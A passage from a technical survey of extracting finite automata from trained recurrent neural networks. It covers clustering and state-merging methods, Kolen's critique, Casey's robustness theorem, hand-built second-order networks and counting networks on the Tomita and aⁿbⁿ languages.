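| 5 | 640 | 0 | 0 |

For language 4, the automaton was already perfect after ten passes, while the network still misclassified 28% of the strings, so the automaton's fidelity to the network was only 72%. For language 3, the automaton after ten passes misclassified almost all the strings and disagreed with its network on at least 91% of them. The error counts of the automaton and the network are much closer for language 5, but they don't show whether both misclassified the same strings.

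Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, found a use for automata that are more accurate than their networks. They looked for small changes to a string that alter the network's classification but not the correct one. When the true language is unknown, an extracted automaton can supply the correct classification. This requires accuracy rather than fidelity, because an automaton that matched its network on every string would never reveal an error.

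*A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* extended the 130-run test to simple recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and multiplicative integration networks. The last of these multiply the hidden and input terms unit by unit as well as adding them. The designs had similar numbers of weights, and all the networks classified their training strings perfectly. The researchers also measured the average number of symbols that must change to move a string into or out of each language.

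| Languages | Average changes needed at length 14 | Designs that yielded a correct automaton |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 7 | 4.00, 4.00 and 1.75 | All five |
| 3 and 4 | 1.30 and 1.22 | All five |
| 5 and 6 | 1.00 and 1.00 | Second-order and multiplicative integration |

The paper is inconsistent about whether multiplicative integration networks succeeded on language 5, since according to another passage only second-order networks did. Even on the easier languages, apart from language 1, most designs rarely yielded the correct automaton in more than half of the runs. For language 2, the automata extracted from simple recurrent networks had an accuracy close to 100%, but only about 10% of them were correct. Accuracy is a weak test for this language because so few strings belong to it.

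The researchers were surprised that LSTMs and GRUs failed on languages 5 and 6. They suggest that these networks do not separate the hidden states of different classes in space, and that the gates distinguish the classes in some other way. If so, k-means could not find the classes, because it uses only distance. The LSTM's memory cell may be part of the problem, since from the paper's description the researchers seem to have clustered only the hidden state. But this can't explain the failure of GRUs, which have no separate cell.

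The limit on k may also have contributed. Hidden states often group by the most recent symbols as well as by class. If the hidden states for each of the four classes of language 5 also separated by the last two symbols, they would form 16 groups, one more than the largest k in the study. Runs with a larger k could have tested this.

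## Merging recorded states that behave alike

K-means requires the number of clusters in advance, and if that number is too small, extraction can't recover the correct automaton. State merging avoids this choice by starting with one automaton state for every recorded prefix, far more than needed, and merging those that appear to be duplicates. The idea comes from grammatical inference, the study of how to learn a grammar from example strings. When the automaton is extracted from a network, the network's hidden states can help determine which automaton states to merge.

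### From a prefix tree to an automaton

1. Run the trained network on sample strings and record its hidden state and verdict after every prefix.
2. Build a prefix tree with one node for every prefix in the sample. An edge labelled a leads from the prefix u to the prefix ua. Attach the recorded hidden state and verdict to each node.
3. Find two nodes with the same verdict whose hidden states are closer than a chosen threshold. Merge them into one node that keeps the edges of both.
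4. Repeat step 3 until no such pair is left.
5. If a symbol now leads from one node to several others, make the automaton deterministic again.
6. Minimise the automaton.

The prefix tree is already an automaton, but it only memorises the sample. Merging creates loops, which let the automaton classify longer strings.

For the toy network, the tree of all strings up to length three has 15 nodes. A threshold of 0.1 merges them into four.

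| Hidden state | Prefixes | On 0 | On 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | The empty string, 1, 01, 11, 001, 011, 101, 111 | To 0.4 | Stays |
| 0.4 | 0, 10, 010, 110 | To 0.6 | To 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 00, 100 | To 0.9 | To 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 000 | Not recorded | Not recorded |

The eight prefixes of length three have no outgoing edges in the tree. Seven of them merge with a shorter prefix and gain its outgoing edges, leaving only 000 without any. If a missing edge counts as a rejection, the automaton accepts exactly those strings, of any length, that don't contain 000.

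A threshold of 0.25 also merges 0.4 with 0.6. From the merged node, a 0 can then lead either back to the same node or to 000, so the automaton is no longer deterministic. One repair is to treat it as a nondeterministic automaton and convert it into an equivalent DFA by a standard procedure. A nondeterministic automaton accepts a string if at least one path through it ends in an accepting state. Here one path can stay in the merged node on every 0, so the automaton accepts every string, including 000, which the network rejected in the sample.

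The other repair is to keep merging: whenever a symbol leads from one node to two, the algorithm merges those two as well. In the example, it would have to merge 000, which is recorded as rejected, with an accepted prefix, so it cancels the whole merge and keeps 0.4 and 0.6 apart. With this repair, the algorithm uses the hidden states only to propose merges and cancels any that conflict with the recorded verdicts.

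### Merging until a contradiction

An early method of this kind, from Alquezar and Sanfeliu's *A hybrid connectionist-symbolic approach to regular grammatical inference based on neural learning* (1994), needs no threshold. The user chooses only how to measure the distance between clusters, and the resulting deterministic automaton is guaranteed to agree with all the examples. According to Jacobsson, the method builds a prefix tree from the network's training strings and keeps merging the closest pair of nodes until the next merge would cause a contradiction. A node can be accepting, rejecting or unknown, because a prefix of a training string may not itself be a training string.

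On the toy network, this procedure first merges the nodes with identical hidden states. Merging the next closest pair, 0.4 and 0.6, leads to the contradiction above, so the procedure stops with the correct four states. This only works if the sample includes strings that produce the contradiction. The network accepts all seven strings up to length two, so if the sample contained only those, the procedure would merge everything into a single accepting state.

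Jacobsson reports that in later tests on at least 15 regular languages, the extracted automata did significantly better on average than the networks. Some of this advantage may come from the examples, because the automaton must match their correct labels even where the network does not.

Vahed and Omlin went further and ignored the hidden states. According to Jacobsson, they recorded only whether a network accepted or rejected each string up to a certain length, then gave these results to an older algorithm by Trakhtenbrot and Barzdin that works on the prefix tree. The algorithm returned the correct automaton more often than extraction by clustering did. This seemed to Jacobsson to be the only experimental comparison of extraction techniques published by 2006.

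Hidden states can still help place a node when the recorded verdicts are not enough. In the toy network's tree, the node 001 has no continuations, so its verdict is compatible with any of the three accepting states. Its hidden state, 0.1, shows which one it belongs to. Determining this without the hidden state requires longer strings, and the number of binary strings doubles with each added symbol.

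### A similarity test on the Tomita languages

Merrill and Tsilivis merged two nodes if the network gave them the same verdict and their hidden states h and k pointed in nearly the same direction:

h·k / (|h| |k|) > 1 − κ, with κ = 0.01.

The left side is the cosine of the angle between the vectors. It ignores their lengths, so the test would be useless on the toy network, whose single positive unit makes every cosine 1. Merrill and Tsilivis used simple recurrent networks with 100 hyperbolic tangent units. Their justification for the test assumes that training drives the values of these units close to −1 or 1.

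If every unit were exactly −1 or 1, the hidden state would always be one of the finitely many corners of a cube. Two corners that differ in one unit out of 100 have a cosine of (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 keeps all corners apart. Merrill and Tsilivis prove that the test also works near the corners. Scale the hidden states and corners to length 1, and suppose each hidden state lies within ε of its corner. Two hidden states that pass the test then belong to the same corner if

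√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε),

where d is the number of units. With 100 units and κ = 0.01, ε has to be below about 0.03. They did not find it necessary to check this condition in their experiments, because a very small κ followed by minimisation worked.

They built each tree from strings of length 10 and tested the automata on 1,000 strings of up to 50 symbols. With 300 strings in the tree, they extracted the correct automaton from all five samples for each of languages 1 to 6. About 25 strings were enough for language 5, although the network had trained on 100,000 strings of length 100. For language 7, three of the five automata were correct and the average accuracy was 99.6%. Even 500 longer strings, of length 15, did not always give the correct automaton for language 7.

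Merrill and Tsilivis also ran k-means with 20 clusters on the same networks. It found the correct automaton for languages 1 to 6 but reached only 57% on language 7. *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent Neural Networks* had never obtained the correct automaton for language 5 or 6 from a simple recurrent network using at most 15 clusters. The extra clusters may explain the difference, but so may the training, because Merrill and Tsilivis's networks had a label for every prefix.

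It is safer to set the merging threshold κ too strictly than too loosely, because minimisation can remove duplicate states but can't undo a wrong merge. For language 2, κ = 0.5 merged too many states and left an automaton that accepts only the empty string. A very strict threshold left many duplicate states, which minimisation reduced to the correct two (not counting the rejecting state).

Comparing verdicts before each merge preserves the automaton's answers on the sample if the merged automaton is deterministic. Merrill and Tsilivis make this claim without the condition, but they allow the automaton to become nondeterministic, and an answer can then change, as the toy network's 000 shows. They also call the extracted automata faithful, but their experiment could not show whether state merging reproduces a network's mistakes, because their networks made none on the test strings. Any automaton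 that was correct on those strings was therefore also faithful. Since the trees contained only short strings, the method would probably miss drift that begins after dozens of symbols, as the grid search does.

### Training past perfect accuracy

The networks reached 100% accuracy on separate test strings within one or two passes through the training data. Merrill and Tsilivis trained them for about 20 more passes and found that extraction kept getting easier. For language 6, the same network had perfect accuracy after 2 passes and after 20, but extracting the correct automaton took far fewer strings after 20.

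They also counted the states left after merging and before minimisation. For languages 1 to 6 this number tended to fall with further training, apart from some sudden spikes. Hidden states for equivalent prefixes were apparently still moving together even though the networks no longer made errors on the test strings. Manolios and Fanelli (1994) had already observed in *First-Order Recurrent Neural Networks and Deterministic Finite State Automata* that networks can become true finite automata if they train for long enough.

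Merrill and Tsilivis speculate that growing weights cause the merging. The weights grew throughout training, and larger weights saturate hyperbolic tangent units, pushing their outputs towards −1 and 1. A later study found similar merging in networks whose units have no upper limit on their output, so saturation can't be the whole explanation.

### How states merge while a network learns parity

*Algorithm Development in Neural Networks* (van Rossem and Saxe, 2025) studies a network trained to output 1 if it has read an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. A two-state automaton can do this task. The network had 100 rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged. It was trained on all binary strings up to length 10, but it was also accurate on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. Training did not obviously require this, since it did not penalize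 errors on longer strings.

To see how the ability to handle longer strings arose, van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton after every pass through the training data. They assigned two prefixes to the same automaton state if their hidden states were less than a hundredth of a standard deviation apart. At first there were few automaton states, because the small starting weights kept all hidden states close together. The automaton then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for every training string. When the training error reached zero, the states began to merge until every transition led to an existing state. At this point, the error on longer strings dropped suddenly for all lengths at once.

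The final automaton had many more than two states, but minimisation reduced it to the two-state automaton for parity. All 103,460 pairs of prefixes that merged had the same correct outputs after every possible continuation. The average distance between hidden states never decreased during training, so the merging was not a side effect of the whole set shrinking.

The proposed explanation relies on continuity. Suppose two prefixes have nearby hidden states and should produce the same outputs, but the network gets only the first right. Moving the second's hidden state towards the first's also moves its output towards the correct value. Merging the two states can therefore be the fastest way to reduce the error.

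To make this precise, they treat the two hidden states and the outputs after each continuation as free to change independently, and approximate the outputs as linear near the two hidden states. The squared distance between the hidden states then ends at

D = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²), where A = D₀ − rNS₀/D₀ and B² = rNT.

D₀ is the squared distance at the start, N is the number of continuations in the training data, and r is how fast training moves the hidden states relative to how fast it changes the outputs. S₀ is the average squared difference between the two prefixes' outputs at the start, and T is the same average for the correct outputs. The distance reaches zero only if A is negative and the correct outputs always agree (T = 0).

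Small starting weights make A negative more easily, because each step through the network initially shrinks distances by some factor G below 1. The condition on A then becomes roughly

C < N G^(n − m),

where m is the length of the shorter prefix, n the length of the shortest continuation and C an unknown constant. With G = 1/2 and n = 0, the factor G^(n − m) is 8 for prefixes of three symbols and 64 for prefixes of six. Longer prefixes should therefore merge more readily, and merging should need enough data and small enough starting weights.

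The experiments agree with these predictions. Pairs of equivalent prefixes merged only if both were long enough, and some pairs of long prefixes never merged, perhaps because their hidden states never came close. When van Rossem and Saxe varied the amount of data and the size of the starting weights, every network learned its training strings. But on strings of length 100, accuracy jumped from 50% to 100% at a sharp boundary between settings where the network kept the full tree and settings where it formed a finite automaton.

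The model also suggests why the tree appears first. A longer prefix passes through the recurrent weights more times, so each training step moves its hidden state further. The hidden states of two equivalent prefixes of different lengths can therefore drift apart before they merge. In the trained networks, this happened more often when the prefixes differed more in length.

A learned automaton can be finite and still be incorrect. Van Rossem and Saxe state that it must be correct if the training data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states the task needs, but this length is too short, as parity shows. Parity needs two states, and a learned automaton could be right on all strings of up to two symbols and still send 111 to a state for even counts of 1s. Two automata with j and k states are guaranteed to be equivalent if they agree on all strings up to length j + k −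 2, so the required length also depends on the size of the learned automaton.

Parity is a favourable case because any two prefixes with the same correct output are equivalent. In the language of strings that don't contain 000, the prefixes 0 and 00 have the same output but must not be merged. Van Rossem and Saxe found qualitatively similar results on randomly generated automata with up to seven states, so the effect is less likely to be peculiar to parity.

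### Inputs that are numbers

A prefix tree is of little use when the inputs are real numbers, because two sample strings almost never begin with exactly the same number. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle, 2025) adapts state merging to such inputs. The edges of its automata are labelled with intervals instead of single symbols, or with one interval per dimension if the inputs are vectors.

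The user first divides the possible inputs into a finite number of classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers. Strings whose inputs fall into the same sequence of classes share a path in the tree. If one string begins with 1.4, −1.07 and another with 3.39, −3.2, they share two edges, labelled with the intervals [1.4, 3.39] and [−3.2, −1.07]. Each node stores the range of the hidden states that reached it. The algorithm then merges nodes as Merrill and Tsilivis do, comparing the midpoints of the ranges, and widens the intervals where edges coincide.

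If two strings follow the same path but the network accepts one and rejects the other, the classes are too coarse and the user must try finer ones. The finished automaton accepts every sample string that the network accepted. It may also accept strings that the network rejects, since merging and widening only add paths. An input outside every recorded interval has no edge to follow, so a sample that is too small can cause wrong rejections.

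Slimi and colleagues report 100% fidelity on all seven Tomita languages, with automata of the same sizes as Merrill and Tsilivis's. On language 6, however, the network's accuracy was 99.89%. A correct three-state automaton would disagree with the network on the strings the network gets wrong, so the fidelity test probably did not include any of them.

The method gave the same sizes and 100% fidelity on new versions of the languages that take numbers between −10 and 10 as inputs. In the new language 4, for example, a string may not contain three negative numbers in a row. These languages depend only on whether each number is negative, so dividing the inputs at zero recovers the original languages. A harder test would use inputs whose class boundaries nobody knows in advance.

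### When distance is misleading

All the methods that compare hidden states assume that states with similar meanings lie close together. Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) call this the clustering hypothesis in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, and point out that researchers had relied on it for years without testing it thoroughly on modern networks.

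The hypothesis can fail in two ways. If equivalent prefixes have distant hidden states, the automaton gets duplicate states. Minimisation can remove these, but each duplicate needs its own recorded transitions. Suppose the toy network had a second unit that stored the first symbol of the string. The prefix 100 could then no longer merge with 00. In the tree of strings up to length three, 100 would have no outgoing edges, so the automaton would wrongly reject 1001. Recording strings of length four would fix this, but if the hidden state never returns near an earlier value, longer strings only extend the tree.

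Prefixes that are not equivalent but have close hidden states are more dangerous, because a wrong merge is permanent. In Servan-Schreiber and colleagues' network for matching first and last letters, the hidden states that follow T and P differ only slightly. A test based on distance and current output could easily merge them and lose the information about the first letter. Checking the continuations would prevent this, as long as the sample includes strings that reach the last letter from both hidden states. Methods that query the network can run it on such strings when needed, whereas state merging is limited to the sample it was given.

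## Whether a network with continuous states contains a finite automaton

An extraction method returns some automaton for almost any network, so the result does not show that the network works like one. In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that such automata can be illusions, because nearby hidden states can move apart over time and because researchers choose how to divide the state space. According to *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020), it is still unclear whether a network trained on a formal language reduces to the corresponding automaton.

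### Nearby hidden states that move apart

Kolen treats two hidden states as equivalent only if they lead to the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Most extraction methods instead group hidden states by their position in state space, which produces incorrect groups if nearby states later diverge.

His example is a network with three hyperbolic tangent units and no input, whose weights he set by hand. It outputs A or B depending on the sign of the first unit. He started it from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. The points first lay on both sides of the output boundary at the seventh step. By the fiftieth, they had spread over the whole attractor, the set of hidden states that the network settles into. A smaller ball would only delay this. Any region therefore eventually splits, and an extraction method records nondeterministic transitions although the network is deterministic.

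The same thing happens in one dimension with the doubling map, another of Kolen's examples. Each step doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole part. Suppose the output is 0 when the number is below 0.5 and 1 otherwise.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First start | 0.300 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.400 |
| Second start | 0.301 | 0.602 | 0.204 | 0.408 | 0.816 | 0.632 | 0.264 | 0.528 |

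The outputs agree up to step 6 and differ at step 7. A finer grid doesn't help, because each step doubles the width of every cell.

A finite automaton is still possible, because a network starts from one particular hidden state and may reach only a few others. The doubling map visits just five values when it starts from 0.3, so a five-state automaton reproduces its output forever. When it starts from an irrational number, its output never settles into a repeating pattern, so no finite automaton can produce it.

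The separation also has to affect the output. Suppose the toy network had a second hidden unit that followed the doubling map, and neither the first unit nor the output depended on it. Nearby hidden states would still move apart, but the network would accept exactly the strings without 000, as before. Two hidden states that differ only in the second unit are equivalent by Kolen's definition.

The first objection is therefore a good reason to distrust extraction by distance, but it doesn't show that a network trained on a regular language lacks a finite automaton. Kolen's three-unit network wasn't trained on a regular language. Kolen also accepts that the network's internal dynamics may not matter to someone who wants only the automaton and will discard the network.

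### Partitions that change the apparent language

Kolen's second example is a point that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer checks it at regular intervals and writes r if it is in the right half and l if it is in the left half. Kolen calls each run of r's followed by a run of l's a sentence. The sentences collected from many such points with different speeds form the language of all strings rⁿlᵐ in which n and m differ by at most one.

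This language is context-free but not regular, so an automaton can recognise it if it has a stack for memory. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the same moving points produce a context-sensitive language, for which a stack is not enough. Kolen concludes that the researcher's bias determines whether a system is equivalent to a finite automaton.

But the non-regular language comes from pooling many points. A single point at a fixed speed produces at most three different sentences when there are two regions, and at most seven when there are three. Every finite set of sentences is a regular language, so the language of a single point is regular. A trained network has one fixed set of weights, so it resembles a single point more than the whole collection.

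The observer also chooses when to check the point's position. The point moves continuously, so checking it twice as often would roughly double the length of each run. The observer has no such choice with a recurrent network, which takes one step per input symbol.

More importantly, the point receives no input and doesn't accept or reject anything. In a network that accepts or rejects strings, f, g and the starting hidden state determine which strings it accepts, so a bad partition can lead to a wrong description of the language but can't change its class. The objection is stronger when the researcher also chooses how to interpret the output, for example by setting the threshold that turns a predictor into an acceptor.

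### What tolerance to noise requires

Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, offered a theory of what happens inside a network that performs a finite automaton's task. His theorem applies to networks that do so robustly, meaning that they still give the right answers when a small error disturbs the hidden state at every step:

h′ = f(h, x) + e, where no component of e is larger than ε.

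Rounding in a digital computer produces errors of this kind. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* presents the theorem that the state space of such a network must contain non-overlapping closed regions, one for each state of the DFA. Each region has a nonempty interior, so it is not just a set of isolated points. From anywhere in a region, the network gives the same outputs as the DFA from the corresponding state. If the symbol a leads from q to p in the DFA, f must map the whole region for q into the region for p.

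A simplified argument shows why. Suppose the errors can also disturb the starting hidden state. For each state q of the minimal DFA, consider the set of hidden states the network can reach, with any allowed errors, after strings that lead the DFA to q.

1. Each collection contains a small cube with sides of 2ε, because the latest error could have moved each unit by up to ε in either direction.
2. No two collections overlap, because prefixes that are not equivalent can't share a hidden state without causing a wrong verdict on some continuation.
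3. The symbol a carries the collection for q into the collection for the next state, because adding a to a string that leads to q gives a string that leads to that state.

A complete proof must also address the boundaries of the collections. Tiňo and colleagues mention that Casey assumes closed accepting and rejecting regions.

The first two steps also limit the number of states. If the network has N units with values between 0 and 1, all the small cubes must fit without overlapping into a cube with sides of 1 + 2ε. At most (1 + 1/(2ε))ᴺ cubes can fit, which is 11 for one unit with ε = 0.05 and 2,601 for two units with ε = 0.01. A non-regular language has infinitely many classes of equivalent prefixes, and each would need its own cube, so no network with bounded units can recognise such a language robustly.

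Casey drew this conclusion in 1996, but his proof contained an error, which he corrected in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages* (1998). Maass and Orponen, in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, proved a similar limit for a broader range of models, including networks of spiking neurons. In their model, even arbitrarily small noise reduces the computing power to that of finite automata.

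Casey's theorem answers Kolen's first objection for robust networks. Hidden states within a region may move apart, but each symbol takes the whole region into a single region, so no transition splits. *Stable Encoding of Finite-State Machines* also sets Casey's result against Kolen's criticism. However, neither the theorem nor a perfect score on a finite set of test strings can establish that a particular trained network is robust.

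### Loops as attractors

Drift is most dangerous in a loop, where a string can repeat the same symbol any number of times. According to Tiňo and colleagues, Casey proved that a robust network needs an attractor for every such loop. The simplest attractor is a stable fixed point, a hidden state that the symbol leaves unchanged and that nearby hidden states return to. The theorem would also allow a chaotic attractor like Kolen's if it stayed inside the region.

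Tiňo and colleagues looked for attractors in trained networks. One of their machines had three states, A, B and C. Both symbols, a and b, left C unchanged, while a also left A unchanged and b switched between A and B. In a network with two recurrent units, they found a stable fixed point for each loop from a state to itself. When the network read b repeatedly from A, its hidden state settled into alternating between two points, one in the region for A and one in the region for B. In another network, a cycle of five states became a cycle of five points.

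Their two-unit network that drifted on long strings had no stable points for two of the four loops in its machine. When they used three units for the same machine, the network developed stable points for all four and generalised correctly, so drift isn't inevitable with continuous units.

A network with small starting weights has only one attractor, so training has to create the others. They appear suddenly as the weights pass certain values, a change called a bifurcation. The network's outputs can also change abruptly at a bifurcation, and Tiňo and colleagues warn that this may disrupt training methods that rely on small weight changes having small effects.

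### Building an automaton into the weights

Omlin and Giles worked in the other direction, starting with a DFA and setting the weights of a second-order network so that it would classify strings of any length as the DFA does. The network has one logistic unit for each DFA state and one more for the output. The unit for the current state should be close to 1 and the units for all other states close to 0. A single positive number H, the rule strength, determines the weights.

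- If the symbol a leads from state j to state i, the weight from unit j to unit i for a is H.
- If a leads away from state j, the weight from unit j to itself for a is −H.
- The weight from unit j to the output unit for a is H if a leads from state j to an accepting state, and −H otherwise.
- Every unit has a constant input of −H/2, and all remaining weights are 0.

For the four-state DFA of language 4 with H = 10, the unit for q₀ starts at 1 and the units for the other states at 0. When the network reads a 0, the unit for q₁ receives −5 + 10 = 5, which the logistic function turns into 0.993. The unit for q₀ receives −5 − 10 = −15 and falls almost to 0. The units for q₂ and q₃ receive −5 and take the value 0.007. The network is now in q₁, with small errors in the unit values.

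These errors don't grow. Suppose the current state's unit is at least 0.98 and the others are at most 0.02. The unit for the next state then receives at least −5 + 9.8 − 0.2 = 4.6, so its value is at least 0.990. Any other state unit receives positive input only from units that are close to 0. At most three states of this DFA lead to the same state on the same symbol, so that unit's input is at most −5 + 3 × 0.2 = −4.4 and its value is at most 0.012. The values therefore stay within the original limits after every symbol, however long the string is. The output unit also stays on the correct side of 0.5.

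The same reasoning covers any DFA with n ≥ 2 states if H is at least 4 ln(4n − 1), which is about 24 for 100 states. This value is conservative because it allows for nearly all states leading to the same state on the same symbol.

Omlin and Giles tested the construction on a random 100-state DFA with 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. The error rate fell steeply between H = 5 and H = 6, and the network made no errors above H = 6.3. In an earlier technical report, they had calculated that H = 10.4 would guarantee perfect classification for this automaton. They also showed that at H = 4 or less, repeated updates pull a unit towards 0.5 from any starting value, so the network gradually loses the stored state.

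A network with continuous units can therefore contain a finite automaton in the full sense that Casey's theorem requires. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* reports Šíma's more general 1997 result that networks with sigmoid units can stably simulate any network whose units switch abruptly between two values. But Omlin and Giles do not claim that training would find weights like theirs.

### Testing whether a network's language is regular

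Blair and Pollack wanted to know which kind of language a trained network had learned. Their procedure refines a partition of the hidden states that the network can reach.

1. Divide the reachable hidden states into accepting and rejecting ones.
2. Build an automaton with one state per region. Add a transition on a symbol whenever at least one hidden state in the first region leads to the second.
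3. If the automaton is not deterministic, split each region so that all the hidden states in a piece lead to the same region on each symbol. Return to step 2.

If the automaton becomes deterministic, it classifies every string exactly as the network does. Each change in the network's hidden state corresponds to one of the automaton's transitions. A deterministic automaton has only one transition from each state for each symbol, so it is always in the region that contains the network's current hidden state. Each region is entirely accepting or entirely rejecting, so the two classifications agree.

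CrySSMEx makes similar splits, but only on recorded hidden states. Blair and Pollack split all the reachable states, so their guarantee covers all strings. The intermediate automata are also informative, because they include every path the network can take. For a network trained on language 2, the second automaton was enough to prove that the network rejects every string ending in 1.

A computer can't carry out these steps exactly on infinitely many hidden states. Blair and Pollack therefore rounded the hidden states to a lattice of points and compared two resolutions. They took the language to be regular if the largest automaton had the same size at both, and non-regular if it grew dramatically. They tested second-order networks with two hidden units, trained on Tomita's small samples.

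| Language | States of the minimal DFA | Extracted states, 200 × 200 points | Extracted states, 500 × 500 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 341 | 881 |
| 3 | 5 | 272 | 808 |
| 4, once the sample was learned | 4 | 2,052 | 7,248 |
| 4, after more training | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 21 | 7 |
| 6, once the sample was learned | 3 | 7,123 | 39,200 |
| 6, after more training | 3 | 3 | 3 |
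| 7 | 5 | 264 | 806 |

The networks for languages 2, 3 and 7 still appeared non-regular after 10,000 passes through the samples. The network for language 4 stopped appearing non-regular between two consecutive passes. Its weights moved a total distance of only 0.004, but the largest automaton on the finer lattice shrank from 2,564 states to the correct four.

The network for language 5 is a useful test of Kolen's first objection because its hidden states formed no obvious clusters, yet the procedure found a small automaton. That automaton had seven states and was not the correct one. Since the procedure merges equivalent states, the network had probably learned a different regular language that fitted the same sample.

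Blair and Pollack don't claim that such growth is proof, and a regular language that needs thousands of states could produce the same figures. The results for language 5 also show that a coarse lattice can inflate the number of states. Rounding is a form of noise, so the large automata show more directly that these networks were not robust.

Tomita's small samples may be part of the cause. Blair and Pollack suggest that a non-regular language may be easier for a small network to fit than the regular one the experimenter intended, and that larger samples might prevent this.

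### Networks that count

Some networks learn non-regular languages because the task requires it. The standard example is aⁿbⁿ, some number of a's followed by equally many b's. In *Representation Beyond Finite States*, Wiles, Blair and Bodén review experiments in which simple recurrent networks with two hidden units read a series of these strings and predicted each next letter. The timing of the first b in each string was unpredictable, but after it the networks had to predict the correct number of remaining b's and then the a that starts the next string.

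The most common solution uses two fixed points. As the network reads a's, its hidden state moves towards a stable fixed point, so its distance from that point records the number of a's. The first b moves the hidden state near an unstable fixed point, and each further b pushes it away. In one network, each a multiplied the distance from the stable point by about 0.775, and each b multiplied the distance from the unstable point by about 1.36. The product is about 1.05, so each b roughly undid the effect of one a. The last b carries the hidden state across the boundary at which the output switches from predicting b to predicting a.

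In an idealised version, the distance starts at 1, each a halves it and each b doubles it. After aaa it is 1/8, and three b's bring it back to 1. This works for any n if the numbers are exact, but the distances for successive n soon become very close. The distance is 0.0039 after eight a's and 0.0020 after nine, so errors of up to 0.001 per step could make the two counts indistinguishable. This illustrates Casey's result that a bounded network can count without limit only if there is no noise.

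The networks in the review were trained on strings with n up to 11. Many also handled 12 and 13, and one reached 18. Backpropagation often found the solution and then lost it, because the right weights lie close to a bifurcation. A different training method, which kept a random change to the weights only if it improved the predictions, produced a network that generalised from n = 42 to n = 49 without seeing the longer strings.

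One could still describe this last network as a finite automaton with about 100 states, but by the same reasoning any digital computer is one, since its memory is finite. Wiles and colleagues prefer to describe the network as a counter with limited precision, because an automaton that had only memorised the training strings would have no states for longer ones. The two extra levels that many networks reached are weak evidence for the counter description, but the matching rates of contraction and expansion support it independently.

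The mechanism extends to aⁿbⁿcⁿ, a context-sensitive language. A second-order network with two hidden units learned to keep two counts at once while reading the b's. It counted down from the number of a's along one direction in the state space and counted up along another to prepare for the c's.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav found in 2018 that gated networks differ in how well they can count. If an LSTM's forget and input gates stay near 1 and the candidate value is near 1 for a and −1 for b, the memory cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's. The values for consecutive counts stay 1 apart because the cell's value is unbounded. The unit that Karpathy and colleagues saw decreasing through each line of text behaves much like such a counter.

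A GRU can't do the same, because its update is a weighted average:

new value = z × old value + (1 − z) × candidate,

where the gate z lies between 0 and 1. With candidates between −1 and 1, the hidden state can never leave that range. Different counts have to crowd together, as they do in a simple recurrent network.

The LSTM's counter is not robust in Casey's sense either, since nothing returns the cell to a whole number. But its errors only add up, so with an error of 0.001 per step, the count could be off by half a unit after 500 symbols. With the same error, the halving counter could already confuse eight a's with nine. An LSTM that counts this way will keep yielding new automaton states as the sample strings get longer.

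## Training networks to have discrete states

Omlin and Giles showed that a network with continuous units can hold the states of an automaton indefinitely, but they calculated its weights from a known automaton. Other researchers changed the network so that training produces discrete or nearly discrete states. Extraction then needs no grid or clustering, because the network's states are the automaton states.

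### Rounding the hidden units

In *Learning finite state machines with self-clustering recurrent networks* (1993), Zeng, Goodman and Smyth tried to stop networks from drifting on long strings. Their conference paper on the same method, *Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks*, reported that the clusters of hidden states eventually merged in 14 of 15 ordinary second-order networks. One network had learned language 4 from strings of up to 15 symbols. Its clusters were clearly separate on those strings but merged on strings of up to 50.

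Rounding the hidden units after training doesn't solve the problem. When Zeng and colleagues added rounding to a network that had classified every training string correctly, its accuracy on those strings fell to 85%. The network's clusters had formed without rounding, so the rounding threshold didn't necessarily separate them. In the toy network, for example, rounding at 0.5 would put 0.6 together with 0.9, as the coarsest grid did.

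They therefore rounded during training as well:

hᵢ = σ(Σⱼₖ Wᵢⱼₖ sⱼ xₖ), with sᵢ = 0.8 if hᵢ ≥ 0.5 and sᵢ = 0.2 otherwise.

The rounded values s, not h, feed into the next step. This makes ordinary backpropagation impossible, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the rounded value unchanged, so the gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the weight. Zeng and colleagues instead calculated the gradient using the slope of the smooth function σ. That slope is largest at the threshold, so a unit close to switching gets a larger correction than one far from it. This "pseudo-gradient" is only a heuristic, but it worked on all the small automata they tried.

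The network for language 4 had four hidden units, so 16 states were possible. It used six of them, and minimisation reduced these to the correct four. Training took about 30% more passes than for ordinary networks, although the stopping rules also differed.

Zeng and colleagues claim that a network that has learned the automaton will classify strings of any length correctly. Rounding guarantees that the network follows the same automaton at every length, but whether that automaton is the right one depends on the training strings.

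### DOLCE: a discrete state plus noise

In *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*, Das and Mozer objected that rounding makes the error jump at some weight values and stay flat between them, which rules out true gradient descent. Their network, DOLCE, makes the rounding gradual. They assumed that the task needs a finite set of true states c₁ to c_T, and that each hidden state h is one of these plus Gaussian noise caused by inaccurate weights.

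If true state i has prior probability qᵢ and noise variance vᵢ, Bayes' rule gives its probability after the network has produced h:

pᵢ = qᵢ G(h; cᵢ, vᵢ) / Σⱼ qⱼ G(h; cⱼ, vⱼ), where G(h; c, v) = exp(−|h − c|²/2v) / (2πv)^(N/2).

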